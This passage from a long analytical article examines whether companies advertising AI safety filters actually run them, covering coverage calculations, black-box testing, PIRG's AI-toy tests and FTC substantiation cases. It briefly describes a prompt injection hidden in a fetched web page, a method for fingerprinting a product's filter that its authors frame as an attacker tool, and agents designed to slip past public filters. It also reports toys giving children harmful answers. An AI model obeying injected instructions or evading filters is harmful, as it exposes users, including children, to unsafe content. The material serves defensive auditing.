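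Mistral lets the deployer choose whether a guardrail blocks requests when the moderation service fails. OpenAI may return an error instead of moderation scores, and code that only checks whether a message was flagged could treat that error as a pass. Bedrock's enforced guardrails are stricter in one respect. AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* warns that if part of a company's software lacks permission to use the guardrail, its calls to the model will fail.

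Failing closed is not always the better choice. A tutor that stops working the night before an exam also lets students down, so the company might prefer to show a page of prewritten help. But if the product fails open, the claim that "every conversation is filtered" will be false whenever the filter is down.

Finally, the record should give the date, the exact model version and the filter version beside each setting. On Bedrock, a product can use a numbered version of a guardrail, which stays fixed, or the working draft, which can still be edited. The record should also note which languages students use. Microsoft trained and tested its four main harm filters on eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others.

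### Where coverage disappears

An inventory of safeguards can become inaccurate soon after an engineer takes it. A backup model is a common weak point because it may go unused for weeks. In Firebase, safety settings belong to one instance of a model and last only as long as that instance, so a developer who creates a second instance for the backup has to supply the settings again. If the developer forgets, nothing in the product will look wrong, because the backup will still answer when the main model cannot.

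Moving to a newer model version can switch off a filter even if no one changes the safety settings. An older Google guide for Firebase, *Understand and use safety settings*, said that Gemini by default blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. A later version of Google's Gemini API guide listed the default as "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for the others. The default is now Off for Gemini 2.5 and later.

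Suppose the tutoring company had built its website on one of the older models and relied on the default. When an engineer replaced the model with a newer one, perhaps by changing a single line, the content filter would have been switched off. An export of the company's safety settings would not have shown the change, because it would have been empty both before and after. The inventory therefore needs to include the model version, and it is safer to set a filter explicitly even when the default is right.

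Filters also change. Google does not update its cloud platform's adjustable content filters for a model it has already released, so a company that stays on an old model keeps the old filter. OpenAI and Mistral plan to keep improving their moderation models, and both warn that deployers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them. Mistral deprecated its previous moderation model on March 31, 2026. Its replacement splits dangerous and criminal content into separate categories, so a deployer that had set one threshold for the combined category now has to choose a threshold for each.

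Streaming shows a reply on the screen a few words at a time, and checking each piece first slows it down. By default, Bedrock holds back each piece until the guardrail has scanned it. In the faster asynchronous mode, it sends each piece immediately and scans it in the background. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that users may see inappropriate content before the scan finishes and the guardrail blocks the rest. OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the model has finished the reply. A student may have read all of it by then, so a deployer that streams replies this way could claim to detect harmful replies, but not to block them.

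A tool call is a model's request for other software to do something, such as search the web. The results go back to the model and may contain text that neither the student nor the company wrote. For example, the AI tutor might look up a web page for a history essay, and the page might contain hidden instructions to ignore the tutor's rules. A jailbreak filter that checks only the student's messages would miss those instructions.

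Safeguards differ in whether and how they check tool calls. OpenAI's moderation covers what the model sends to a tool and what comes back, if these appear in the conversation, but not the tool's name or description. Some companies send all their AI traffic through a gateway, a program that sits between their products and the models. In agentgateway's gateway, a guardrail reads ordinary message text by default but reads tool calls only if a developer changes a setting. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes checks that can run before a tool is used and after it returns a result, but the developer has to add them at each point.

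Several of OpenAI's moderation categories, including harassment and illicit advice, work only on text. If a student uploads a photo without accompanying text, the service returns a score of 0 for those categories, and anyone reading the logs could think the photo had been checked for them and passed.

### Calculating coverage

A filter's coverage is the share of conversations in which it runs. It equals the number of conversations on routes where the filter is on, divided by the number on all routes. At the tutoring company, the content filter runs in 28,000 of 40,000 conversations, so its coverage is 70%. The jailbreak filter's coverage is 0%.

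The company promises on its website that both filters run in every conversation, so it also needs to know the share of conversations that have both. That share depends on whether the filters run on the same routes, so multiplying or averaging the two percentages will not give it. The table shows how the figures would change if the company altered its settings or had an outage.

| Situation | Content filter | Jailbreak filter | Both |
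|---|---|---|---|
| As the inventory finds it | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Content filter added to the phone app | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Content filter added to all routes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak filter added to the website only | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Jailbreak filter added to the app and backup only | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Outage sends half the website's conversations to the backup | 35% | 0% | 0% |

The 70% figure is for an ordinary day and doesn't reflect the outage, so the company should calculate coverage for the worst day in its logs as well as the average.

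These figures also assume that the filter never fails. Suppose a typical conversation on the website has ten messages from the student and ten replies, the filter checks all 20, and 0.1% of checks time out and let the text through. If the failures are independent, the chance that a conversation has at least one unchecked message is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. That is roughly 550 of the website's 28,000 conversations a day, and the share of all conversations that the filter fully checks falls from 70% to about 68.6%. In practice, failures tend to cluster during outages, so they would probably affect fewer conversations but leave more of each unchecked.

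A loss of 1.4 percentage points would hardly matter if the company claimed to filter "most conversations", but it promises to filter every one. Even after it extended the filter to every route, the same failure rate would leave gaps in about 800 conversations a day.

### How common the problem is

Google, Microsoft and AWS's guides to these settings explain how to change a default, but they do not give the number of customers who do so. The defaults do not indicate that number either, because nearly all the companies that need a Gemini filter might set one, or hardly any might. Klymok's case concerns one product, and the moderator who replied mentioned that other users had reported similar problems but did not say how many.

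Vendors could measure part of this. For example, Google receives any safety settings with each request, so it could calculate the share of requests with every adjustable filter off. That share would probably overstate the problem, because some deployers run their own filters, which Google cannot see, and a program that sorts invoices may not need one.

The useful figure for safety-washing is narrower. It is the share of companies advertising a filter that have it running on every route they claim. To find it, a researcher would have to compare companies' public claims with their private configurations. A questionnaire would be a poor substitute, because the tutoring company could truthfully answer that it uses a content filter. Without such a comparison, it would be a guess to say either that most companies never switch their safeguards on or that the tutoring company is unusual.

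## Testing the product as customers receive it

Parents, school districts and reporters cannot export the tutoring company's settings, so they can only send messages to the product and read the replies. Engineers call this black-box testing. It can show convincingly that a product fails, but it gives much weaker evidence of why.

### What a single reply can tell an outsider

Suppose a tester asks the AI tutor for something dangerous and it declines. A filter may have blocked the request or the reply, or the model may have refused because of its training or because the company told it to discuss only schoolwork. The tester sees much the same message in every case, since most apps turn a filter's error code into an apology.

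A harmful answer is just as ambiguous, because it looks the same whether the filter was off, was missing from that route, timed out or made an error.

Whether testers need to see a product's settings depends on what the company has claimed. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that the toy company Curio tells parents in its app that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". This is a promise about how the toys behave, so a single conversation can contradict it. When testers set the age on a Curio toy to 5, it would still talk about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology. People can disagree about whether that counts as discussing violence, but they don't need to see the toy's settings to debate it.

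The claim "We use a jailbreak filter" is about a mechanism, so no single reply can confirm or refute it. A tester needs many replies and some idea of what to expect from them.

### Working out whether the filter is on

Suppose a tester has 50 jailbreak prompts and knows from earlier trials that the filter blocks 90% of such prompts when it is on, and that the model refuses 60% of them with no filter. The tester sends all 50 to the AI tutor, which refuses 32. The tester would have expected about 45 refusals with the filter on and about 30 with it off.

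The way to measure this evidence is to ask how probable the result is in each case. Any particular sequence of 32 refusals and 18 answers has a probability of 0.6³² × 0.4¹⁸ if the filter is off, and 0.9³² × 0.1¹⁸ if it is on. Dividing one by the other gives

(0.6 ÷ 0.9)³² × (0.4 ÷ 0.1)¹⁸ ≈ 159,000.

The result is therefore about 159,000 times more probable with the filter off than with it on. Each refusal favors "on" by 1.5 to 1, but each answer favors "off" by 4 to 1, so the 18 answers outweigh the 32 refusals. If anything, this ratio is too favorable to the company, because with the filter on, the model would probably also refuse some of the prompts that the filter missed, making the expected refusal rate higher than 90%.

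The probability that the filter is off depends on both this ratio and what the tester believed beforehand. Someone who had seen a convincing screenshot of the settings might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the filter is on. After this test, their odds should be about 159 to 1 that it is off.

A figure as large as 159,000 should make a tester suspicious of the assumptions behind it. The figure is correct only if the prompts are independent and the reference rates of 60% and 90% hold for this product. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail.

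| Situation | Refusal rate if off | Refusal rate if on | Refusals | What the result favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 60% | 90% | 32 of 50 | Off, by 159,000 to 1 |
| The prompts are ten requests, each worded five ways | 60% | 90% | 32 of 50 | Off, by about 11 to 1 |
| The filter is a poor one | 60% | 65% | 32 of 50 | Neither |
| Both assumptions hold, but the tutor refuses more | 60% | 90% | 45 of 50 | On, by 82,000 to 1 |
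| The model already refuses whatever the filter would block | 90% | 90% | 45 of 50 | Neither |

Prompts are often less independent than they look, because people who write jailbreaks tend to reuse a trick that works. If the tutor treats all five wordings of a request alike, 50 prompts provide only about as much evidence as ten. A ratio of 11 to 1 is still a good reason to ask the company questions, but it is a weak basis for accusing it of anything.

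The test also cannot distinguish a filter that is switched off from one that works poorly. If the filter raises the refusal rate only from 60% to 65%, 32 refusals are about equally likely whether it is on or off. The difference may hardly matter to a parent, but it determines whether the company has to switch the filter on or replace or tune it.

A high refusal rate is just as easy to misread. If the tutor's instructions to stick to schoolwork already make the model refuse everything the filter would block, 45 refusals out of 50 are no evidence that the filter exists.

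The tutoring company can measure its own reference rates by running a copy of the tutor with the filter on and then off. An outsider could rent the same model from the vendor and run a similar test, but would have to guess the company's instructions to the model and might not even know which model it is. The maker of the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a talking toy, advertised it as using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with the maker and had seen no traffic from the maker's domain (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*).

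### How much a clean test rules out

Now suppose the company sets up its filters and tries 300 harmful prompts on the website, and the tutor gives no harmful answers. The failure rate could still be about 1%, because a tutor with a 1% failure rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 trials. The test therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

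Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. After 50 clean trials the limit is about 6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Very small tests need the exact calculation instead. By that calculation, a manager who tries two crude requests before launch and sees two refusals can rule out only failure rates above about 78%.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the traffic. If students made 200 harmful requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean two harmful answers a day, or about 730 a year. A company whose filter stopped every prompt in a test of 300 could fairly report that result, but could not claim that the filter stops everything.

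The figure also applies only to the kind of conversation tested. Three hundred clean trials on the website are no evidence about the phone app, which needs its own 300. The backup model is even harder for an outsider to test. About one in ten test conversations might reach it, but the tester could not tell which. Only the company can deliberately send test prompts to the backup model.

The length of test conversations also matters. Three hundred single questions are weak evidence of how a product behaves half an hour into a conversation, which is when some products have failed worst.

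### What PIRG found in AI toys

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys for its 2025 report. They were Kumma, the teddy bear made by FoloToy; Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; Robot MINI, a plastic robot; and Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket that has nothing to do with xAI's chatbot. Robot MINI could not hold an internet connection, so the group could fully test only the other three.

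The researchers asked each toy a list of questions, including where to find dangerous objects and what it knew about sex, drugs and violence. They asked such questions at the start of a conversation and again later in longer ones, lasting ten minutes to an hour. No children took part, but specialists in developmental psychology reviewed the approach. Murray and colleagues give no failure rates. They describe the results as a sample of what the toys can say, because the toys did not always answer the same question in the same way.

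In short conversations, all three toys tended to dodge questions about mature topics or refer the user to an adult. They differed more on questions about where to find dangerous objects. Curio's Grok refused most of these, though it suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3, with its age set to 5, told users where to find plastic bags and matches. Kumma told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags.

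Kumma's answer about knives shows why testers should define what counts as a failure before they start. The bear advised asking an adult for help, but it also mentioned a kitchen drawer and a knife block on the countertop. A lenient scorer could mark that answer safe because of the advice, while a strict one would mark it a failure.

Kumma behaved much worse in the longer conversations. It discussed sexual topics in graphic detail for up to an hour and brought up some that the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers had raised the subject first, sometimes persistently, and thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. Still, a test with only short conversations would have missed the worst of Kumma's behavior. The group now advises parents to try a toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child.

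OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". There is no obvious reason for a filter that reads each message separately to weaken after half an hour, so refusals that fade over a conversation may well have come from the model. This is weak evidence, because a conversation can also drift toward a harmful subject through messages that a filter would not flag individually.

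Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model through a website. When the researchers switched to a model from Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to light a match. News reports sometimes confused the two models. Fox News, for example, attributed the advice about knives and pills to the Mistral model, but the researchers had recorded it under GPT-4o. A test report does little to help engineers fix the product unless it records which model gave each answer.

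OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week of the report. It told NPR that FoloToy had violated its policies, which forbid using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" minors (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*). Futurism reported that FoloToy first promised to withdraw Kumma, then suspended sales of all its products during what it called an "end-to-end safety audit".

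Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy began selling Kumma again after a week-long audit, and that its website offered owners two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI answered when asked whether OpenAI had formally restored FoloToy's access to its models. RJ Cross, one of the PIRG researchers, said a week seemed fast for such significant changes.

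PIRG retested FoloToy's Kumma bear in December 2025, and it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* quotes the group's verdict that the bear was "better behaved" and calls it "meaningful external validation". That seems a fair description of the improvement, but the retest cannot show what caused it. FoloToy had tightened its content rules, upgraded its safeguards and apparently changed the model. PIRG had also published many of its questions by then. Nothing suggests that FoloToy simply blocked those topics, but a tester who plans a retest should keep some prompts private.

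These tests show that a product failed, but not whether any setting was off, or which one. The best evidence about Kumma's configuration came from asking its maker, FoloToy. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that the company told PIRG it did not use OpenAI's filters and had developed its own moderation system. The transcripts don't show whether that system was off during the first tests or was running and missed what the bear said.

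Kumma is not a clear case of safety-washing either. Murray and colleagues point out that FoloToy, unlike some of its competitors, did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails. A parent might have inferred some protection because the product was a teddy bear, but there was no specific statement about a filter that the tests could contradict.

The problem has continued since Kumma's first version. In December 2025 PIRG also got the Alilo bunny to discuss sexual topics, after about twenty minutes, compared with ten for Kumma. In November 2026 the group published tests of seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the same bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items. Their safeguards also became less reliable as conversations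 went on. Belsky's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys the group had flagged. The retailers could act on the toys' behavior without knowing anything about their filters.

### Identifying a filter from outside

Researchers have found that a product's mistakes can help identify the filter it runs, because different filters make different mistakes. If a product refuses harmless messages that only one particular filter would mistake for harmful, it is probably running that filter.

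Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test in *Peering Behind the Shield*. They take a copy of a filter the product might use and run an optimization program to write messages that this filter wrongly flags but that other filters and the model should accept. They then send the messages to the product and count the refusals. Because the model would normally answer such messages, a refusal suggests that the filter blocked the message. This solves the main problem with ordinary jailbreak prompts, which the model itself may refuse. They also use a variant of the test to look for filters that check the model's replies.

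To reach a verdict, they compare the product's refusal rate with the rate at which the candidate filter flags the same messages when tested directly. They divide the refusal rate by the flag rate, cap the result at 1 and square it. A score above 0.5 counts as a match, so the product's refusal rate has to be more than about 71% of the filter's flag rate.

The researchers built 11 small products on each of two models. One product in each set had no filter, and the others each had a different one. They then tested every product for each of four open-source filters. When the filters screened incoming messages, all 88 verdicts were correct. However, these verdicts came from only 22 products, all built in a laboratory. A commercial product with long instructions, several filters and frequent updates could be harder to test.

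To write the messages, the tester also needs a copy of the filter. The method works for open-source filters and perhaps for modified versions of them. It would not work directly for a filter that a vendor keeps on its own servers, as the tutoring company's vendor might. If the product doesn't match the filter, the tester has learned only that this one filter is probably absent, and another could be running in its place.

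The method is most useful when a company names an open-source filter in its advertising, because testers then have a specific claim to check. But Yang and colleagues present it mainly as a tool for attackers, since someone who knows which filter a product runs can design attacks against that filter. A company therefore has a legitimate reason not to name its filter in public, even though this makes its claim harder to verify. It could instead tell a school district's security team in confidence.

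### Proving that a filter ran

A company that wants people to believe its claim could supply the proof itself. Jin and colleagues, whose work on false claims about safeguards came up earlier, designed a system called proof-of-guardrail for this. It lets a user confirm that a particular filter ran before a particular reply, without seeing the company's private instructions to its AI. It works as follows:

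1. The company publishes the code of a small program that contains the filter and its settings and controls everything going into and out of the AI agent. It loads this program into an enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.
2. The hardware measures the program by computing a hash, a short string that acts as a fingerprint. Changing even one line of the code produces a different hash. The company loads its private agent only after this, so the agent is not part of the measurement.
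3. A user sends a message. The program runs the agent under the filter's control and produces a reply, and then computes a second hash from the message and the reply.
4. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement containing both hashes. The company does not hold the signing key, so it cannot forge one.
5. The user checks that the signature is genuine, that the first hash matches the published code, and that the second matches the message and reply on their own screen.

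The user still has to trust the enclave's supplier, which was AWS in the experiments, to measure the code correctly and protect the key. The enclave also called outside services, including the Llama Guard filter. The proof covers how the program made those calls, but the user has to decide whether to trust the services that answered them. The same arrangement might suit the tutoring company, whose filter belongs to its vendor. The company could prove that the tutor called the filter, but not that the vendor ran it properly.

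Jin and colleagues tested the system by altering a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100, and the reply shown to the user in another 100. The user's check caught all 210 changes. The system's security depends more on the cryptography than on these results, which mainly show that they had assembled the parts correctly.

The filter and the agent took 25 to 38% longer to run inside the enclave. In one test, the average time to generate a reply rose from about 2.1 seconds to 2.8. Producing the signed statement took another tenth of a second, and checking it took the user about 5 milliseconds. The computer cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the same agent, mainly because the enclave needs much more memory. But the ordinary computer cost only about 1 cent an hour, so the one with the enclave cost about 19 cents, or roughly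 $140 a month if it ran continuously. A company the size of the tutoring business might need several machines, but the price alone would probably not rule the system out.

A user could receive valid proof that a filter ran along with a harmful reply, because the filter can miss unsafe content. Llama Guard 3, whose weak results were described earlier, had an F1 score of 0.56 on unsafe content. F1 combines the share of unsafe content a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1.

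A dishonest company can also study the filter's code, which has to be public, and design an agent whose harmful replies get past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a genuine proof. A flaw in the measured program could let the private agent bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the agent to written instructions, which cannot run as code, and asking for proofs only from filters that researchers have tested and generally recommend. Few parents will read a filter's source code, so most users would have to rely on those recommendations.

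Each proof also covers only one reply. The tutoring company could run the system on its website and publish thousands of valid proofs while its phone app had no filter. Students using the app would receive no proof, and would notice only if they knew to expect one.

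## Deciding how much evidence the claim needs

Before making an objective claim, a US advertiser must have evidence for it, which lawyers call substantiation. This rule makes the tutoring company responsible for checking the filters. If the company never checked, the FTC can act against it without first showing that a filter was off.

### From a sunburn remedy to a general rule

The rule comes from a 1972 FTC decision about Un-Burn, a sunburn remedy made by the drug company Pfizer. *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation?* (Shaheen, Mudge and Russell, 2011) reprints the decision. Pfizer advertised that Un-Burn anesthetized nerves and stopped pain fast. It had injected the product into guinea pigs and tested it against bacteria, but never tested whether it numbed sunburned skin in people. Its marketing director relied on assurances from Pfizer's medical staff, a review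 of the literature on the two active ingredients, and a look at competitors' claims.

The FTC held that it is unfair to make a product claim without a "reasonable basis". It reasoned that checking a claim costs society less when the manufacturer does it, because the manufacturer has the equipment and the knowledge, while a family cannot test everything it buys. An unsupported claim also takes sales from competitors.

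The FTC's commissioners dismissed the complaint against Pfizer anyway, because their staff had not shown that the company's reliance on medical literature was unreasonable. The staff had argued that only well-controlled scientific tests would do, but the commissioners thought that medical literature or clinical experience might sometimes be enough. They gave no weight to competitors' advertisements. They also noted that Pfizer had no written report of its evidence, and said that a reasonable one, made in good faith before the product went on sale, would have helped its case considerably.

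Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, recalls that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases "in a major and lasting way". FTC staff still had to make the case against Pfizer, but they could win by showing that the company lacked a reasonable basis for its claims, without proving that Un-Burn didn't work.

In its 1984 policy statement, the FTC gave a second reason for the rule. An objective claim implies that the advertiser has good grounds for it, so a claim without them is deceptive as well as unfair. The rule also covers implied claims, as long as the FTC's interpretation of the advertisement is reasonable. The tutoring company therefore needs evidence for what parents will infer as well as for what it states. It needs the same evidence when it makes claims to a school district, because the FTC also applies its substantiation requirements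 to claims made to businesses, as Fleischaker (2026) explains in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*.

### The six factors

The amount of evidence needed for a reasonable basis varies by claim. The 1984 statement lists six factors, often called the Pfizer factors. The 1972 opinion listed only five, which included how much consumers rely on the claim but not the benefits of a truthful claim. The table applies the six factors to the tutoring company's claim that content and jailbreak filters protect every conversation.

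| Factor | At the tutoring company | Effect on the evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | A specific claim about safety, with no exceptions | More |
| Product | A chatbot for children, with filters that parents cannot see | More |
| Consequences if false | Less supervision, and harmful replies that a filter might have stopped | More |
| Benefits if true | Parents can choose a safer tutor | Somewhat less |
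| Cost of the evidence | A few hours to export the settings, longer to test the filters | More for settings, less for performance |
| What experts consider reasonable | Checking the configuration of each route | More |

The company's best argument for a lower standard is that truthful claims have benefits. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* makes this argument about breakfast cereals. Manufacturers competed by advertising their cereals' health benefits, which taught the public about nutrition. A false claim would have done little harm, and demanding more proof might have kept useful information from shoppers. This is a fair objection to requiring expensive evidence, but it has little force against requiring a configuration export, which takes so little effort that hardly any company with working filters would stay silent to avoid producing one.

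As a rough calculation, suppose that exporting and reading the settings for all three routes takes an engineer five hours and costs $500, and that the company is already 95% confident that the filters are on. With a 5% chance that they are off, the check is worth doing if a false claim would cause more than $10,000 of harm, because 5% of $10,000 is $500. At 99% confidence, the threshold rises to $50,000, but one serious incident involving a child could easily cause more harm than that.

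The case for extensive performance testing is less clear, because someone has to write the harmful prompts, run them on each route, score the replies, and repeat the work when the model changes. A company needs little of this testing to claim that a filter runs. But "protected by" also implies that the filters do some good, so a company that uses the phrase should run at least a modest test on the live product, and a larger one if it promises that the filters "block" or "prevent" harm.

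For health and safety claims, the FTC usually requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Shaheen and colleagues quote its definition, which covers tests and other evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Experts can disagree about whether evidence meets this standard. In 2009 a federal judge refused to hold the supplement maker Lane Labs in contempt of an earlier FTC order because credible experts differed over its evidence. The next year, an appeals court sent the case back so that each claim could be examined more closely.

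Experts could disagree about how well a jailbreak filter works, since they might score borderline replies differently, but they would have little reason to disagree about whether a tutoring company had ever set one up in its phone app.

### Claims that mention their own evidence

An advertiser can raise the standard of evidence it must meet by describing the evidence it has. If an advertisement says something like "tests prove", the FTC expects the company to have at least the evidence it advertises. Images, such as people in lab coats, can have the same effect.

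The FTC applied this distinction to painkillers in the 1980s. Under the FTC's *In the Matter of Bristol-Myers Company, et al* (1983), the company could advertise its painkillers as proven safer and more effective than others only if it had two well-controlled clinical tests. For claims that they were free of side effects, it needed a reasonable basis. In *American Home Products*, an appeals court upheld an order against another painkiller manufacturer. Before claiming outright that its product was superior, the company had to either run two such studies or disclose that there was a substantial question about whether the claim was true.

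The claim "We use a jailbreak filter" needs only a reasonable basis. "Independent tests show that our jailbreak filter stops 99% of attacks" needs independent tests of the tutor itself, with enough trials to support the 99% figure. The vendor's own test would not be enough, because it was neither independent nor run on the tutor. A company can also imply evidence through design. If the tutoring company's status page showed a green light beside "Jailbreak filter", parents could reasonably assume that something was checking the filter continuously, and an export from last spring would not support that.

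### What each kind of evidence can prove

A good way to judge a piece of evidence is to ask whether it would look different if the jailbreak filter were off. A vendor's brochure would not, because the vendor publishes the same one for customers who have set up the filter and for those who haven't. A copywriter who was 60% confident that the filter was on before reading the brochure should still be 60% confident afterward.

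The table ranks six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, by how well they support the claim that a filter is in use.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor brochure | The vendor offers the filter | Whether the deployer set it up |
| Vendor benchmark | How the filter did on the vendor's test material | Whether the deployer set it up, and how it handles the deployer's users |
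| Security certificate | An auditor examined certain controls on a date or over a period | Anything outside the audit's scope, which may include the filter |
| Dated configuration export | The filter was set on the listed routes that day | Whether the product calls it, and what changed later |
| Tests of the live product | How the product handled the test messages | Which safeguard was responsible, and how other routes behave |
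| Continuous logs | The filter ran on each logged message | Whether its decisions were right, and what happened on routes without logs |

The brochure and the benchmark, however detailed, support the claim that a safeguard is available but not that it is in use, because the vendor wrote both without looking at the deployer's product. A certificate is slightly stronger evidence of use, but only because an auditor might have looked at the filter settings. If the audit didn't cover those settings, the certificate is no better evidence of use than the brochure, though customers who don't read its scope may think it is.

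The order of the last three is less fixed. Live tests rank above an export because they can expose a filter that is set but never called, as Klymok's may have been. But if the model alone refuses every test prompt, only the export would show that no filter was set. Logs are the best evidence for "every conversation" because they cover ordinary traffic and record failures. The tutoring company would need all three to fully support its sentence.

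Evidence also goes out of date. Fleischaker advises supporting present-tense claims with current evidence. Suppose the tutoring company exports its settings every 90 days, and an engineer turns off the website's content filter just after an export. By the next export, about 2.5 million conversations would have gone unfiltered, while the company's most recent record still showed the filter on.

### When a company can rely on its supplier

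No deployer can verify everything its vendor says, and the law does not require it to. In the Un-Burn case, the FTC accepted that a valid test of a similar competing product might have given Pfizer a reasonable basis for its claim, if Pfizer had known of the test, verified it and relied on it. But the FTC also considers facts that a prudent advertiser should have discovered. It questioned whether evidence about separate ingredients applied to the finished product in the conditions where people would use it.

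By this reasoning, a deployer can rely on its vendor for facts that only the vendor controls. It can reasonably repeat Google's claim that Google always blocks content that endangers children, if the claim appears in Google's current documentation and covers the model and access route the deployer uses. It can also rely on a vendor's benchmark if it uses the same version of the filter, at the same threshold, on similar messages. The FTC took a similar approach in 2010 orders against Nestlé and the supplement company Iovate. For certain health claims, it accepted studies of an "essentially equivalent" product, which broadly meant one with the same active ingredients in the same form and dose.

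It is unreasonable for a deployer to rely on the vendor for facts about the deployer's own settings, which the vendor may not know and the deployer can look up. It is also unreasonable to trust a vendor's summary when the vendor's own detailed results contradict it, or when customers have reported failures.

The case of Workado, an Arizona company, shows what can go wrong even when a supplier's figures are genuine. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it advertised as 98.3% accurate and trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built or trained the underlying model. Students in Norway had created it for an undergraduate thesis and released it for anyone to use. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

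The students had tested the model on both academic and other text and posted the results online. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the academic results and ran no tests of its own, although it sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. On a mix of human and AI non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

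In a press release, the FTC contrasted the advertised 98% with "just 53 percent" accuracy on general content. The 53% came from the students' tests and is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. It leaves out the model's accuracy on human writing, so the fairer comparison is 98.3% with the overall accuracy of 74.5%. If the 53% and 74.5% came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model would have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. The gap between 98.3% and 74.5% is still large, and Workado could have found it by reading its supplier's results.

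In August 2025, the FTC voted 3 to 0 to approve a final order against Workado. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the order bars the company from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence that is "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must keep that evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement and must send the FTC compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and none of its nine provisions requires a payment.

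The tutoring company would repeat Workado's mistake if it advertised a benchmark its vendor had run on adults' messages, because children write differently and ask different things. Its position on the jailbreak filter is worse because it never ran the filter, while Workado did run the model whose accuracy it advertised.

### Pieces Technologies and the very small number

In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data for these summaries.

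The Texas attorney general concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied this and told the HIPAA Journal it strongly believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also argued that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations.

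By the rule of thumb for clean tests, supporting a rate that low would mean checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough for such a test, but a summary counts as evidence only once someone has compared it with the patient's record. The result would also depend on which errors the checker counted as severe.

According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the settlement requires Pieces, for five years, either to explain what any advertised accuracy measure means and how it calculated the figure, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces paid no penalty, but it may not misrepresent its products' accuracy, its testing methods or its monitoring procedures, and it must tell customers about known or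 reasonably knowable limitations.

The tutoring company would have the same problem if it advertised that its filter "stops 99.9% of harmful content", because readers would need to know what the company counted as harmful. The ban on misrepresenting monitoring procedures is the most relevant to safeguards, because a company can break such a ban by advertising monitoring that nobody has switched on.

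Both cases concerned how well a product worked, and both ended in settlements, so applying them to a filter that is off takes some inference. The duty to have suitable evidence carries over easily, but the excuses carry over less well, because a deployer can check whether it has set a filter, while Pieces could dispute what "severe" meant. Texas may also be willing to compare a deployer's claims with its practices. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that the state interprets its consumer law as letting it challenge any public statement that departs from a company's practices, even if no consumer relied on it.

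### False claims and unsupported claims

The FTC alleged that Workado's accuracy claim was false or misleading, "or was not substantiated at the time". These are separate charges. A claim is false if the facts contradict it, and unsupported if the company lacked a reasonable basis for it at the time. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a note in the Duke Law Journal, stressed that an unsupported claim breaks the law even if it is true.

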